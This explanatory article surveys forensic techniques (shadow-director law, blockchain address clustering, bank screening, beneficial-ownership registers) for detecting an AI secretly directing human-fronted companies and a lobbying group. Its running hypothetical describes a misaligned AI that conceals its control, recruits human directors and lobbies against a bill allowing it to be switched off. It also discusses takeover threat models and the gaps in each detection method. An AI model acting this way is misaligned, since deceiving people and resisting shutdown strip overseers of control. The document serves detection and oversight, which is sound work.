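# Forensic techniques for detecting AI direction behind human firms, accounts and campaigns

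## What would count as finding an AI behind a human front?

Forensic detection of AI direction means using financial, corporate, textual and behavioural evidence to find out whether an AI is making the decisions of a company, online account or political campaign that appears to be run by humans. Interest in the subject comes from research on misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Such a system would need people to sign a lease or appear before a parliamentary committee on its behalf. Investigators originally developed most of the techniques to use against money launderers, tax evaders, spammers and propagandists, and it is unclear how much of the method still works when the controller is not a person.

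In a hypothetical case, three small companies and a lobbying group operate in the same country. One company trades securities, another writes software under contract, and the third rents out server space. The lobbying group campaigns for cheaper electricity for data centres and against a bill that would let a regulator switch them off. All four have human directors with real passports, who sign the accounts and attend meetings, and no director sits on two boards. But one AI makes the decisions for all four, and each morning it sends the directors encrypted messages telling them which contracts to bid for, whom to hire and which legislator to call. Two of the directors know that the messages come from an AI, and the rest believe they work for a wealthy investor who avoids phone calls.

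### The terms

A *front* is a firm, account, organisation or person that appears independent but acts for a hidden controller. The three companies, the lobbying group and their directors are all fronts. *AI direction* means that an AI chooses the goals and makes the main decisions, whoever signs, speaks or pays. It doesn't include a human using AI as a tool, however heavily. *Linkage* is evidence that several entities share one controller, whether human or AI. *Attribution* means naming the controller behind an action, or naming the AI model and its operator, the party that runs it. An investigator who proves that one paymaster controls all four organisations has established linkage but not yet attribution.

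Company law already has a concept close to AI direction. Under Part 10 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, a "shadow director" is a person on whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act". The *National Minimum Wage Manual* of HMRC, the British tax authority, describes someone who is not formally listed as a director but controls the company's activities to a significant extent. Professional advice alone does not make the adviser a shadow director. Witney, writing on the duties that shadow directors owe, observes that it is quite hard to become one, since it is not enough for the directors to seek an outsider's advice. This is only an analogy, because the statute applies to a "person" and an AI is not one in law. But the test is a good one to borrow, because it depends on whether the directors habitually follow instructions, regardless of who signs the documents,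 and it separates advice from direction, a distinction that also matters for AI.

The last of these terms, the *point of no return*, is the time after which humans can no longer regain control, whether or not harm is yet visible. The idea comes from Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which defines it a little more broadly, as the day on which people working to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before any AI holds visible political power, though Kokotajlo allows that the loss might also be gradual. In a much larger version of the example, the point of no return might be the afternoon on which the switch-off bill fails in committee, even if nobody has been hurt and the vote gets little press coverage.

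### Five findings, and the evidence each would need

Someone who suspects the four organisations could try to establish five things. The last two are the hardest to prove.

1. The entities share a controller.
2. Someone is concealing the link.
3. Software produces the activity.
4. An AI makes the decisions.
5. It is a particular AI, and it serves particular aims.

The obvious way to look for a shared controller is to trace the money. A single account may have supplied the starting capital of all four organisations, or the trading firm's profits may reach the lobbying group through the server company. A shared address, a shared accountant, or annual filings that arrive within the same hour would be weaker signs. Unrelated firms can have these in common too; one formation agent, for example, can give hundreds of them the same address. So the investigator needs either a link that unrelated firms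 rarely share or several weaker signs that do not all have the same innocent cause.

Common control is ordinary and mostly lawful. Under the Companies Act, a parent company does not, for several purposes, become a shadow director merely because a subsidiary's board habitually obeys it. Proving concealment therefore requires more than a link between the firms, such as a false statement or silence where there was a duty to speak. Suppose the lobbying group assured a committee in writing that it had no commercial backers while the server company paid the group's rent through an intermediary with no other business. That would be good evidence that someone intended to hide something, but it wouldn't show whether a human was responsible.

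Signs that software is doing the work are probably the easiest to collect. For example, directors' emails arrive at four in the morning, seconds after the message they answer, or letters from four supposedly unconnected offices share the same phrases. But software can do nearly all of an operation's work while people decide its purpose. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, describe a campaign that the AI developer Anthropic discovered in September 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack around thirty organisations. AI agents performed 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, but the spying still served the group that had set them to work, so even automation on that scale does not amount to AI direction.

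Evidence that an AI makes the decisions would come mostly from inside the organisations. The best would be the morning messages, especially any showing that the AI decided to set up a lobbying group before a human had suggested one. If the AI went offline for two days and all four organisations stopped bidding and hiring, that would prove that they depend on it, but not that it directs them, since a firm can also depend on its accounting package. Disagreements between the AI and the directors are a better test. If the AI gives way when a director objects, it looks like an adviser, but if directors repeatedly give way or lose their posts, they are accustomed to act on its instructions in very much the sense of the statute.

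Outsiders can see little of this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues set out six basic questions for their own field, intrusion into computer networks, and consider current approaches poorly equipped to answer them. The questions include which activity is agentic and which is human-directed, whether an incident belongs to a coordinated campaign, and under whose authority an agent is acting. Boardroom decisions leave sparser records than network intrusions, where the defender at least has logs of what the intruder did.

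Proving that an AI directs a front doesn't establish which AI it is or whose aims it serves. More than one model may be involved. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention an attack on the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A provider's customer records might show which models were used, but it is harder to establish whose aims they serve. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes "secret loyalties", in which the head of an AI company has its AI workforce build next-generation systems that covertly serve that one person and pass the loyalty on to their successors. Researchers have already demonstrated proof-of-concept models that hide their true goals. An investigator could therefore identify the exact system that writes to the four boards every morning and still not know whether the campaign against the switch-off bill serves the AI's own ends or those of somebody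 at the company that trained it.

### Three cases that look alike

The same bank statements, filings and emails could come from three different arrangements. In one, a human entrepreneur owns all three companies, funds the lobbying group and uses AI for everything from pricing to press releases. In another, a human criminal hides behind nominees, people who lend their names to a company that someone else controls. In the third, which is the arrangement in the example, human directors follow an AI's instructions.

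| | Owner who uses AI for everything | Criminal behind fronts | AI with obedient directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the entities share a controller? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is someone concealing the link? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Does software produce the activity? | Nearly all of it | Often | Nearly all of it |
| Who makes the main decisions? | The owner | The criminal | The AI |
| Whose aims do they serve? | The owner's | The criminal's | The AI's own, or those of whoever shaped it |

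The AI's column matches the criminal's on concealment and the owner's on automation. An investigator who proves a hidden link will look for a criminal, and one who notices the automation will think of a busy entrepreneur. Either explanation is far more familiar than the true one and may well satisfy a bank or a regulator.

The line between the entrepreneur and the AI is also less clear than it looks in the table. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the writer's own view, describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to examine every recommendation. The other follows its AI blindly, trades far more often and, once such systems reliably beat human traders, makes much more money. The second firm's owner still chose the goal and can still close the business, so this is not yet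 AI direction. It would be close to AI direction if the owner had not overruled the system in three years and no longer knew on what grounds to do so.

Andres Knobel, who studies company ownership at the Tax Justice Network, takes a legal approach in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). The article orders businesses by how directly humans take part in them, from an artisan who sells shoes without a company to a hypothetical "humanless" company that an AI agent sets up and runs. Two cases near the humanless end bear on the example. In one, a secretive human owner has an AI design the scheme, including invented names and fabricated passport images. In the other, somebody asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe, and the agent decides by itself to test the design's appeal by selling the shoes, and forms a company under a false identity to do so. The paperwork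 could be identical in both cases, but the AI controls the business only in the second.

Knobel proposes requiring every company to have at least one human with a verified identity, preferably a resident of the country, who can be held liable. That would stop a company with no humans, but the four organisations in the example would pass, since each has several such people. The rule would still be of some use against them, because a director who faces personal liability has a reason to talk.

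### The dispute over visible traces

How much any of this matters depends on a disagreement about what an AI's rise to power would look like from outside.

One side holds that nobody can take control of an economy or a state without leaving visible traces. Such control requires property, payrolls, contracts and votes, and each of these involves another party who keeps records. On this view, an AI that stays small enough to hide is too weak to matter, and as it grows it acquires bankers, auditors, tax inspectors and competitors. A forum post, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, describes a conflict between staying hidden and gathering money, allies and computing power. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, writing about human extinction rather than seizures of power, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would have to persuade humans to help it and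 also hide its actions long enough to succeed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, regard financial controls and safety regulation as layers of protection already in place. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which may leave time to notice it, and they include the recruitment of human assistance among the signs to watch for.

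The opposing view accepts that an AI would leave traces but denies that they would warn anybody, because a trace gives warning only if someone recognises what left it. In the example, every record is genuine and carries a human name. The bank has a profitable client, the tax office receives its tax, and the legislator has met a constituent about electricity prices. Recruiting human helpers looks like ordinary hiring until somebody knows that an AI is doing it. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that if human allies bought the sites and rented the servers from which AIs operated, these would officially be human property, and the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. MIRI argues that there need not be a seizure of control to notice, because people will hand control over willingly. By the time anyone interprets the records correctly,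 it may be too late to stop the AI.

### How a test can go wrong

Anyone who wants to settle such a question with evidence needs to know how often the tests are wrong. A few terms from statistics and forensic science recur throughout the subject. The figures here are illustrative.

The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that a test flags. If a test for hidden AI direction flags 20 of 1,000 honestly run companies, its false positive rate is 2 per cent. People often mistake this figure for the share of flagged companies that are innocent, which can be much larger.

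The *base rate* connects the two. It is the share of all cases that are what the test is meant to detect. If 5 in every 10,000 companies were AI-directed fronts, the base rate would be 0.05 per cent. At a rate that low, even a fairly accurate test may flag many more honest firms than fronts.

Suppose investigators want to attribute the lobbying group's letters to a particular AI model and have writing samples from four models. *Closed-set identification* means choosing among known candidates, here the four models, so blind guessing would be right a quarter of the time. A closed-set test always returns one of the four names, even when the letters came from a fifth model. *Open-set identification* also allows the answer "none of these". If 30 letters out of 100 came from a model outside the collection, a closed-set test would misattribute all 30, while an open-set test might leave some of them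 unassigned. An AI that its developer had never released, or that someone had secretly retrained, could easily be missing from the collection.

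## Can blockchain records reveal who or what controls a wallet?

A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone can read a public blockchain such as Bitcoin. If the four organisations in the example hold some of their money in bitcoin, a stranger can look up the amount and time of every payment they have made with it, and the addresses at both ends. An address is a string of letters and numbers that works like an account number, except that no bank keeps the holder's name on file and anyone can create thousands for free. A US federal court, in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), called bitcoin transactions "both uniquely anonymous and uniquely public".

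Spending from an address requires a private key, which is a kind of password. A wallet is the software that manages the keys. Analysts treat the whole ledger as a *transaction graph*, a network whose nodes are addresses or wallets and whose edges are payments. The graph alone shows only that money went from one string of characters to another. To identify a controller, an analyst has to work out which addresses are controlled together and then link that group to a name.

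### Grouping the addresses

The main tool is the *common-input rule*, also known as the multi-input or co-spend heuristic. A single bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses. The sender needs the private key to each address, so one party probably controls them all. Schwinger (2024) points out in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* that the original Bitcoin white paper mentions this idea.

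These links are transitive. If addresses A and B are inputs to one payment, and B and C are inputs to another, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if they never appeared in the same payment.

*Change-address rules* extend the cluster. Someone who spends bitcoin from an earlier payment must spend the full amount received in that payment, and the surplus, or change, goes back to the sender, often at a new address. If an analyst can tell which output is the change, the new address joins the sender's cluster. *Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions* (2021) describes both the change-address and common-input rules and notes that most Bitcoin analysis still relies on common inputs.

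Here is how a bookshop's five addresses might end up in one cluster.

| Payment | What the ledger shows | What the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B pay a publisher together | A and B share an owner |
| 2 | B and C pay the rent together | C joins A and B |
| 3 | C spends 0.5 bitcoin: 0.4 goes to a printer, 0.0998 to the new address D, and the rest is the fee | D is change, so it joins too |
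| 4 | D and E pay a courier together | All five share an owner |

No payment drew on more than two of the addresses, and A and E never appeared together. The analyst got all five right only because every inference along the way was correct.

Suppose a dentist in another city has a cluster of three addresses, F, G and H. Some payment schemes let strangers combine their inputs in one transaction. If the bookshop contributes E to such a transaction and the dentist contributes F, the common-input rule merges their clusters into one, with eight addresses and one supposed owner. This creates fifteen false pairs, since each of the bookshop's five addresses now appears to share an owner with each of the dentist's three. Merging two clusters of a thousand addresses each would create a million false pairs. An investigator looking for fronts would report that the bookshop and the dentist have the same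 controller.

Errors of this kind occur in real data. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) applied a common-input rule to Cardano, another public blockchain, and found "superclusters" that false links had probably created. The study also grouped addresses by their delegation part, which some Cardano addresses include to show where the holder has delegated voting weight in the network. But a user can hold funds at an address whose delegation part points to somebody else.

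Even a correct link can mislead, because the common-input rule links addresses by who holds their keys. An exchange may hold all the keys for thousands of customers who have no connection to one another. Similarly, hundreds of unrelated firms may share a formation agent's address.

### How often the rules are wrong

To measure the errors, researchers need wallets whose contents they already know, and such data are scarce. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), which brought clustering to wide attention, Meiklejohn and colleagues made purchases from and deposits with Bitcoin businesses to learn which addresses those businesses used. Two years later, Nick obtained better data for testing clusters. According to *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019), Nick exploited a flaw in BitcoinJ, a program for lightweight wallets, to obtain the true contents of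 37,585 users' wallets and compare them with the clusters that several rules produced.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) reports that the common-input rule can by itself identify more than 69 per cent of the addresses in a lightweight wallet of this kind. That is impressive for one rule applied to public data, but the figure doesn't measure how many other people's addresses the rule would wrongly include. Harrigan and Fretter attribute the rule's success mainly to people's habits of reusing addresses and combining them unnecessarily. The addresses of a controller without those habits would presumably be harder to cluster.

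Change-address rules have measured error rates. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested about two dozen versions on transactions whose change output was already known. Each rule could pick the right output, the wrong one or none. The table shows four of the rules. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates, assuming each payment had two outputs, one of them change.

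| How the rule picks out the change | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other output is a round amount (loosest version) | 46.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Its later spending uses the same "lock time" setting | 30.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| It is smaller than any of the inputs | 30.6% | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| Its later spending has the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 31.3% |

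The quality of a cluster depends heavily on the rules used to build it. The rule based on lock time, which sets the earliest time the network may accept a payment, is fairly reliable when it produces a result. The rule based on the number of outputs is wrong almost a third of the time. Stricter versions of the round-amount rule make fewer mistakes but also identify the right output less often. The strictest version picked the wrong output in 0.1 per cent of cases and the right one in 10.7 per cent.

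A small error rate per payment can still make a large cluster unreliable. If a rule is wrong once in a hundred answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false link among a hundred answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. *Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions* explains that a program cannot detect its error once it has mistaken somebody else's address for a change address and that address has taken part in many other payments. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* warns that wrong clusters can lead to missed or even false convictions.

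### Finding a name

Clusters have no names attached, so investigators have to get the owner's name elsewhere, usually from an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and generally has to check its customers' identity. When a cluster sends coins to an exchange, investigators can subpoena the account holder's details. They may also seize a laptop or notebook containing keys. If the target is a business that serves the public, they can buy something from it and see which address receives the payment. Leaked databases and court files supply more names.

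The method is powerful because investigators who identify the owner of one address can attribute every address in its cluster to that owner. But if the method wrongly merges a bookshop's addresses with those of an identified dentist, they will attribute the bookshop's payments to the dentist.

A front makes the controller of a wallet even harder to identify. The exchange would hold a genuine passport for the server company's real director, who did open the account, so the trail would end at the person whose role is to be found. It might still be worth following if the same cluster also paid the lobbying group's bills, since investigators would then have a link between the company and the group, and somebody to question.

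### The Bitcoin Fog case

The most detailed court test of these methods came in the American prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, the alleged operator of Bitcoin Fog, a "mixer" that obscures where its customers' coins came from. According to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), the case concerned some $400 million of alleged laundering, and the government's experts associated more than 900,000 addresses with the mixer using Reactor, a commercial tracing program from Chainalysis. Reactor relies on common inputs, on behaviour typical of particular services (such as transaction sizes and lock times), and on outside information such as leaks.

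The defence called this junk science, arguing that the software had not been peer reviewed and had no known error rate. Its expert Jonelle Still, who worked for Chainalysis's rival CipherTrace, described Chainalysis's attributions as "unverifiable". Fortune (2024) reported Still's further objection that no standards body oversees the companies that do this work.

Under American rules, a judge must decide whether expert testimony is more likely than not the product of reliable methods before a jury may hear it. The judge considers, among other things, the method's known or potential error rate, and Schwinger notes that official guidance from 2023 says the judge should receive an estimate where possible. Judge Randolph Moss admitted evidence from Chainalysis's software without such an estimate. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* accepts that Chainalysis "does not gather and record an error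 rate in a central location", but finds the software highly reliable and, if anything, conservative.

Moss relied on several checks of Reactor's results. The FBI had sent test transactions through Bitcoin Fog and traced five of its addresses by hand, and Reactor had identified four of them. A cooperating defendant had reviewed a list of clustered addresses and found 99.9146 per cent of them correct. The FBI's expert testified that records subpoenaed from exchanges routinely matched Reactor's attributions. Even the defence's expert considered the common-input rule "highly reliable", though the same expert considered the behavioural rule "error-prone". The court gave the latter opinion little weight because CipherTrace was developing a competing version of the behavioural rule.

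These checks are good evidence that Reactor usually works, but they don't establish an error rate. The Chainalysis witness knew of no false positives, but this is less reassuring because the company keeps no central record of its errors. The 99.9146 per cent figure comes from one person's review. If the same rate held for Bitcoin Fog, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses would be wrong, but nobody showed that it did, and false mergers tend to add addresses in batches. The test transactions measured whether Reactor could recognise the mixer's own addresses, not how often an analyst could match a customer's deposit to the later withdrawal. The case therefore provides no figure for how much mixing reduces the chance of tracing someone.

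The court had stronger grounds for relying on the common-input rule, because anyone can check its results against the public ledger with what the opinion called "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". The behavioural rule depends more on Chainalysis's own knowledge of each service. It also suits very large participants, who make enough payments to leave a recognisable pattern. A server company that pays eleven suppliers a month may never make enough payments to leave one.

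The jury that convicted Sterlingov in March 2024 had evidence besides Reactor's output, including forum posts, internet-address analysis and material found in his possession. *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Tests DOJ Theory*, from index.vn, reports that the appeal was mainly about whether the case belonged in Washington. The appeal court upheld the conviction and, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, found that sufficiently reliable forensic evidence linked Sterlingov to the service. Investigators can therefore expect an American court to hear such evidence, at least from a competent witness. In another case that Schwinger describes, a court excluded an expert who could not name any tool he had used to review blockchain transactions.

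### Can anyone recognise an AI's wallet?

Even if the cluster and the name are both correct, it is still unclear who or what decides on the payments. A blockchain accepts a payment if the signature is valid, whether a person, a script or a language model caused the wallet to sign. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, counts this neutrality as a possible advantage for AI agents, since a blockchain can ensure that their transactions are treated the same as a human's. It also means that an investigator can't identify an AI from the format of the record.

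Researchers have recently tried to define an AI-run wallet. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that is powered by at least one large language model and meets four conditions: it holds assets or the means to pay, plans and carries out transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and "co-pilot" systems, in which the AI proposes a transaction and a person confirms it.

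Most of these distinctions concern facts that the blockchain doesn't record. Suppose the software company pays a contractor 2,000 dollars in cryptocurrency. A director may have typed in the payment, or approved it with one click because the AI suggested it. A script may send the same amount on the first of every month. Or an AI may have hired the contractor and paid the bill without telling anybody. The blockchain entry could be the same in all of these cases.

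Other classifications of blockchain agents are also useful to someone who can inspect the software, but they don't provide a way to tell from payments alone which kind of software made them. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by what a user gives them: a question to answer, an instruction to carry out or a goal to pursue. It called the goal-pursuing kind "largely experimental" in 2025. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) reviews 317 works and arranges systems by how they connect to a blockchain, from those that only read data to those that sign transactions by themselves or work in groups.

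Proof that an agent controls a wallet would not prove AI direction either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* criticises developers who claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It argues that the wallet provides automation rather than autonomy, because the agent can pay and trade without a person approving each step. Whoever administers the server can still switch the agent off. Even Romandini and colleagues' most advanced agents pursue objectives that a user has defined.

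Some agents will be easy to identify because they identify themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes accounts and identity standards that are meant to let users and other agents find an agent, judge its reputation and check that it isn't posing as many agents at once. These suit an agent that wants customers, but an AI behind a front has no reason to register and can use an ordinary account. Newer account types, which let the holder program spending rules or delegate signing, leave a visible trace, but people can use them too.

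The remaining evidence is the wallet's behaviour. Payments that continue around the clock, or that follow a price change within a second, suggest software. It is harder to tell whether that software is a language model or a simpler bot. Alqithami observes that a language model's output can vary even when its input is identical, so one possible sign is a wallet that reacts at machine speed but does not always respond the same way to the same conditions. However, a person who keeps adjusting a trading bot could produce much the same pattern.

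Language models may also favour particular forms of money. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an article for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, mentions an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute in which 36 models made monetary decisions in 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins, whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, for 53 per cent of payments, and Bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79 per cent of the time. This pattern would be nearly useless as a sign of AI control, because plenty of people pay in stablecoins and save in Bitcoin.

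No published study seems to test whether analysts can recognise an undeclared AI-run wallet. Such a study would need wallets known to be run by people, by scripts and by AI agents, with the labels hidden from the analysts. Without one, nobody can state a false positive rate for any of the signs above, and a claim to have identified an AI from its payments alone is a guess.

The base rate of agent activity is also unknown. Wu says the data needed to assess the intersection of AI and blockchain "barely exists" and lists the amount of agent activity among the things that still need independent measurement. The figures that do circulate can mislead. For example, the token of Virtuals, a platform for launching AI agents, had a market value of $500 million to $800 million, but that reflects what traders would pay for the token and is a poor measure of what agents spend. Agents do make lawful payments.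 According to Wu, these take place mostly on Ethereum, another large blockchain, and on networks built on top of it, usually in stablecoins and under preset spending limits. Any agent making such payments could cause a false alarm in a search for misaligned agents.

The two rules with the best evidence behind them don't apply to ordinary payments on Ethereum, where most agents do business, because each payment comes from a single account and returns no change. Analysts have to look for other links, such as several accounts that pay into one customer's deposit address at an exchange, or accounts whose transaction fees are covered by the same payer. *Toward Web 4.0* describes intermediaries that pay fees on behalf of accounts, but if an intermediary serves thousands of clients, sharing it is no stronger evidence of common control than sharing a bank.

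### Which of the five findings the ledger supports

Public ledgers are most useful for showing that entities share a controller. If a server company and a lobbying group repeatedly spend from their addresses in the same transactions, and neither a custodian nor a pooling scheme explains it, one party very probably holds both sets of keys. Links based on change addresses are less reliable, and their reliability depends on the rule used to identify those addresses.

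Showing concealment requires evidence from outside the ledger, such as the lobbying group's assurance to the committee. A payment on the ledger could then prove that assurance false. The timing of transactions sometimes reveals automation, but the lack of a pattern doesn't rule it out, since software can pay bills once a month just as a bookkeeper can.

The ledger offers almost no direct evidence of whether an AI makes the decisions or whose aims it serves. It may offer a lead if the cluster that funds all four organisations also pays a company that rents out AI models or computing power. That company may have customer records, and perhaps logs of what the customer's system did. An investigator could learn more from those logs than from tracing more payments. But the lead exists only if the customer paid in cryptocurrency, and a business with human directors can pay for its servers from an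 ordinary bank account.

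## Can bank and company records expose hidden control of a firm?

Most companies keep their money in ordinary bank accounts. Outsiders can't search these as they can a public blockchain, but banks, unlike blockchains, keep records of who their customers are.

When a company opens an account, the bank checks the identity of the company and of the people behind it, a procedure known as "know your customer". The bank's software then screens the company's payments. If staff can't explain unusual activity, the bank sends the government a *suspicious activity report*, which records a suspicion and may not lead to any further action. In the US, these reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department.

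### What each bank sees

Suppose the trading company in the example pays the server company a monthly fee for advice. The server company sends some of the money to an intermediary, which pays the lobbying group's rent. Each uses a different bank.

| Whose bank | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Trading company | A monthly fee to a server firm | What the server firm does with the fee |
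| Server company | The fee, and a payment to an intermediary | Where the intermediary sends the money |
| Intermediary | Money that arrives and goes to a landlord the next day | Whose office the landlord is letting |
| Lobbying group | Salaries and donations | The rent, which somebody else pays |

Only the intermediary's bank has much reason to be suspicious. An investigator's main difficulty is knowing which banks to ask. With court orders for all four sets of records, the investigator could reconstruct the chain in an afternoon. The records would be good evidence of a link and, since the group told a committee in writing that it had no commercial backers, of concealment too.

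Traditional screening would not help much with that. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Arnold (2026) explains that such screening relies largely on fixed rules, such as whether a payment reaches a reporting threshold or a name matches a sanctions list. Nobody in the example is on a list, and rent is seldom large enough to be flagged.

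### How software scores an account

Graph methods look for suspicious chains of payments without needing a tip-off. They use a transaction graph, as blockchain analysts do, but with bank accounts as the nodes. A typical model describes each account by a few numbers, such as how many parties pay into it and how long the money stays. It then adjusts those numbers according to the accounts at the other end of each payment. After two rounds, an account two payments away can affect the result. The model then turns the numbers into a score, using weights learned from accounts that investigators have already classified. Staff review the accounts with the highest scores.

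A toy example shows how this method can point to the right group of accounts but rank them wrongly. The intermediary starts with a suspicion score of 0.9 and every other account with 0.1. Each account's new score is half its old score plus half the average score of the accounts it deals with. The server company deals with the intermediary and three ordinary accounts. Those four scores average 0.3, so the server company's score rises to 0.2. The landlord's only visible payer is the intermediary, so the landlord's score rises to 0.5. The innocent landlord now ranks well above the server company, which is the one hiding something.

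Researchers usually judge such systems by two figures. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are criminal, and *recall* is the share of criminal accounts that the system flags. Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 accounts belong to launderers, and the system flags 400 accounts, 60 of them launderers'. Its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 15 per cent. The other 340 flagged accounts belong to innocent customers, who come under review even though the false positive rate is only about a third of 1 per cent.

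Arnold's strongest evidence for machine learning comes from Project Hertha, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The experiment compared learned models with fixed rules for finding patterns of financial crime in retail payment systems, which carry payments between many banks. According to Arnold, the models were 26 per cent better at identifying kinds of criminal behaviour they had not been trained on.

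That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many schemes the older system caught. If it had caught 50 of 100 new schemes, a relative gain of 26 per cent would bring the total to 63, but if it had caught 10, the total would be below 13. Arnold adds that the rules had missed these behaviours "entirely", which leaves no obvious baseline for a percentage. The paper gives neither precision nor recall, and it doesn't specify whether the payments were real or synthetic. Synthetic payments have perfect labels because the researchers planted the crimes themselves, but a model that finds planted crimes may do worse on real ones.

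### Pooling what the banks know

Hertha's vantage point matters as much as its software, because the operator of a payment system can follow money from one bank to the next. Aurora, another project of the same institution, combines data across institutions and borders. Arnold reports that Aurora has shown collaborative analysis can improve detection rates, but doesn't say by how much. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a more ambitious programme that aims to learn, without anyone sharing sensitive data, how criminals move money around the world.

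The law is a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. In Arnold's example, a bank in Singapore cannot train its model on the transactions of a bank in London. European data protection rules limit how banks can pool payment records across borders, and regulators want banks to explain their decisions, which is difficult with the most complex models. Arnold proposes a legal exemption that would let banks pool records, with names replaced by codes, solely to train models that detect the financing of weapons programmes.

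Pooling would let a single observer see the chain in the example, but a model might not flag it. Such models learn from past money laundering, which involves hiding the proceeds of crime, while the trading company earns its profits lawfully and pays tax on them. Its only unusual payment is somebody else's rent, and many honest companies pay for odd things through agents.

### Registers of owners

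Investigators can also look for a common controller in company records. A *beneficial owner* is a human who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if its shares are held in other names. Many countries require companies to disclose their beneficial owners, following a recommendation by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. If four companies named the same beneficial owner, those disclosures would be enough to link them.

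In the US that possibility has largely disappeared. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required FinCEN to build a register of beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over a company or hold at least 25 per cent of it. FinCEN's original rule covered about 32.6 million companies. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted all those formed in the US, leaving about 20,000, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). The exemption also covers American companies with foreign owners, and a foreigner can form one in much the same way as a resident.

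The change is now permanent unless a court reverses it. In August 2026 the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announced the final rule and a plan to delete what Americans had reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would relieve millions of law-abiding owners of a burden without compromising national security. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to restore the requirement and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains that the exemption remains in force during the case and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting the data.

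American investigators must therefore rely on poorer substitutes. GAO found that most states collect the names of a corporation's officers or directors but not its shareholders, and the people named may not control the company. New York has its own law on the ownership of limited liability companies, but according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), it took effect with a narrower scope than its drafters first intended. Banks must still ask who owns a company when it first opens an account, but since February 2026 they no longer have to ask again for each further account unless they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer or their own risk procedures require it. The American Bankers Association objects in the ABA Banking Journal (2026) that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying owners.

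Britain's public register lets anyone look up a company's "people with significant control", generally those who hold more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes or have some other way of controlling the board. In November 2025 the registry began requiring directors and these controllers to verify their identity. EU countries keep registers too, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access in 2022. Legislation passed in 2024 gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists.

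EU countries must let founders set up at least private limited companies online. Knobel, in ACAMS Today, writes that Estonia can register a company in under two hours. To keep out AIs with forged identities, Knobel would suspend remote company formation until officials can tell whether the person on the video is real. Knobel would also repeat the check whenever a company changes owners, since an AI could otherwise buy an existing company.

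### An honest owner who obeys an AI

Better identity checks would catch invented people. They would not catch AI direction, and a case with no deception in it shows why.

Suppose a woman owns every share of a small delivery company and is its only director. Each morning she asks an AI what to charge, whom to hire and which depot to close, and she does whatever it recommends. The register correctly names her as the owner, and the bank has a copy of her real passport. The only trace of the AI in these records is a monthly payment to a software provider, which thousands of other companies also make. The records would look the same if she rejected half of the AI's advice.

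A person filing a firm's ownership report couldn't name an AI as a controller, because the American definition covers only individuals. A company register can be complete, accurate and up to date and still not record who or what makes the firm's decisions.

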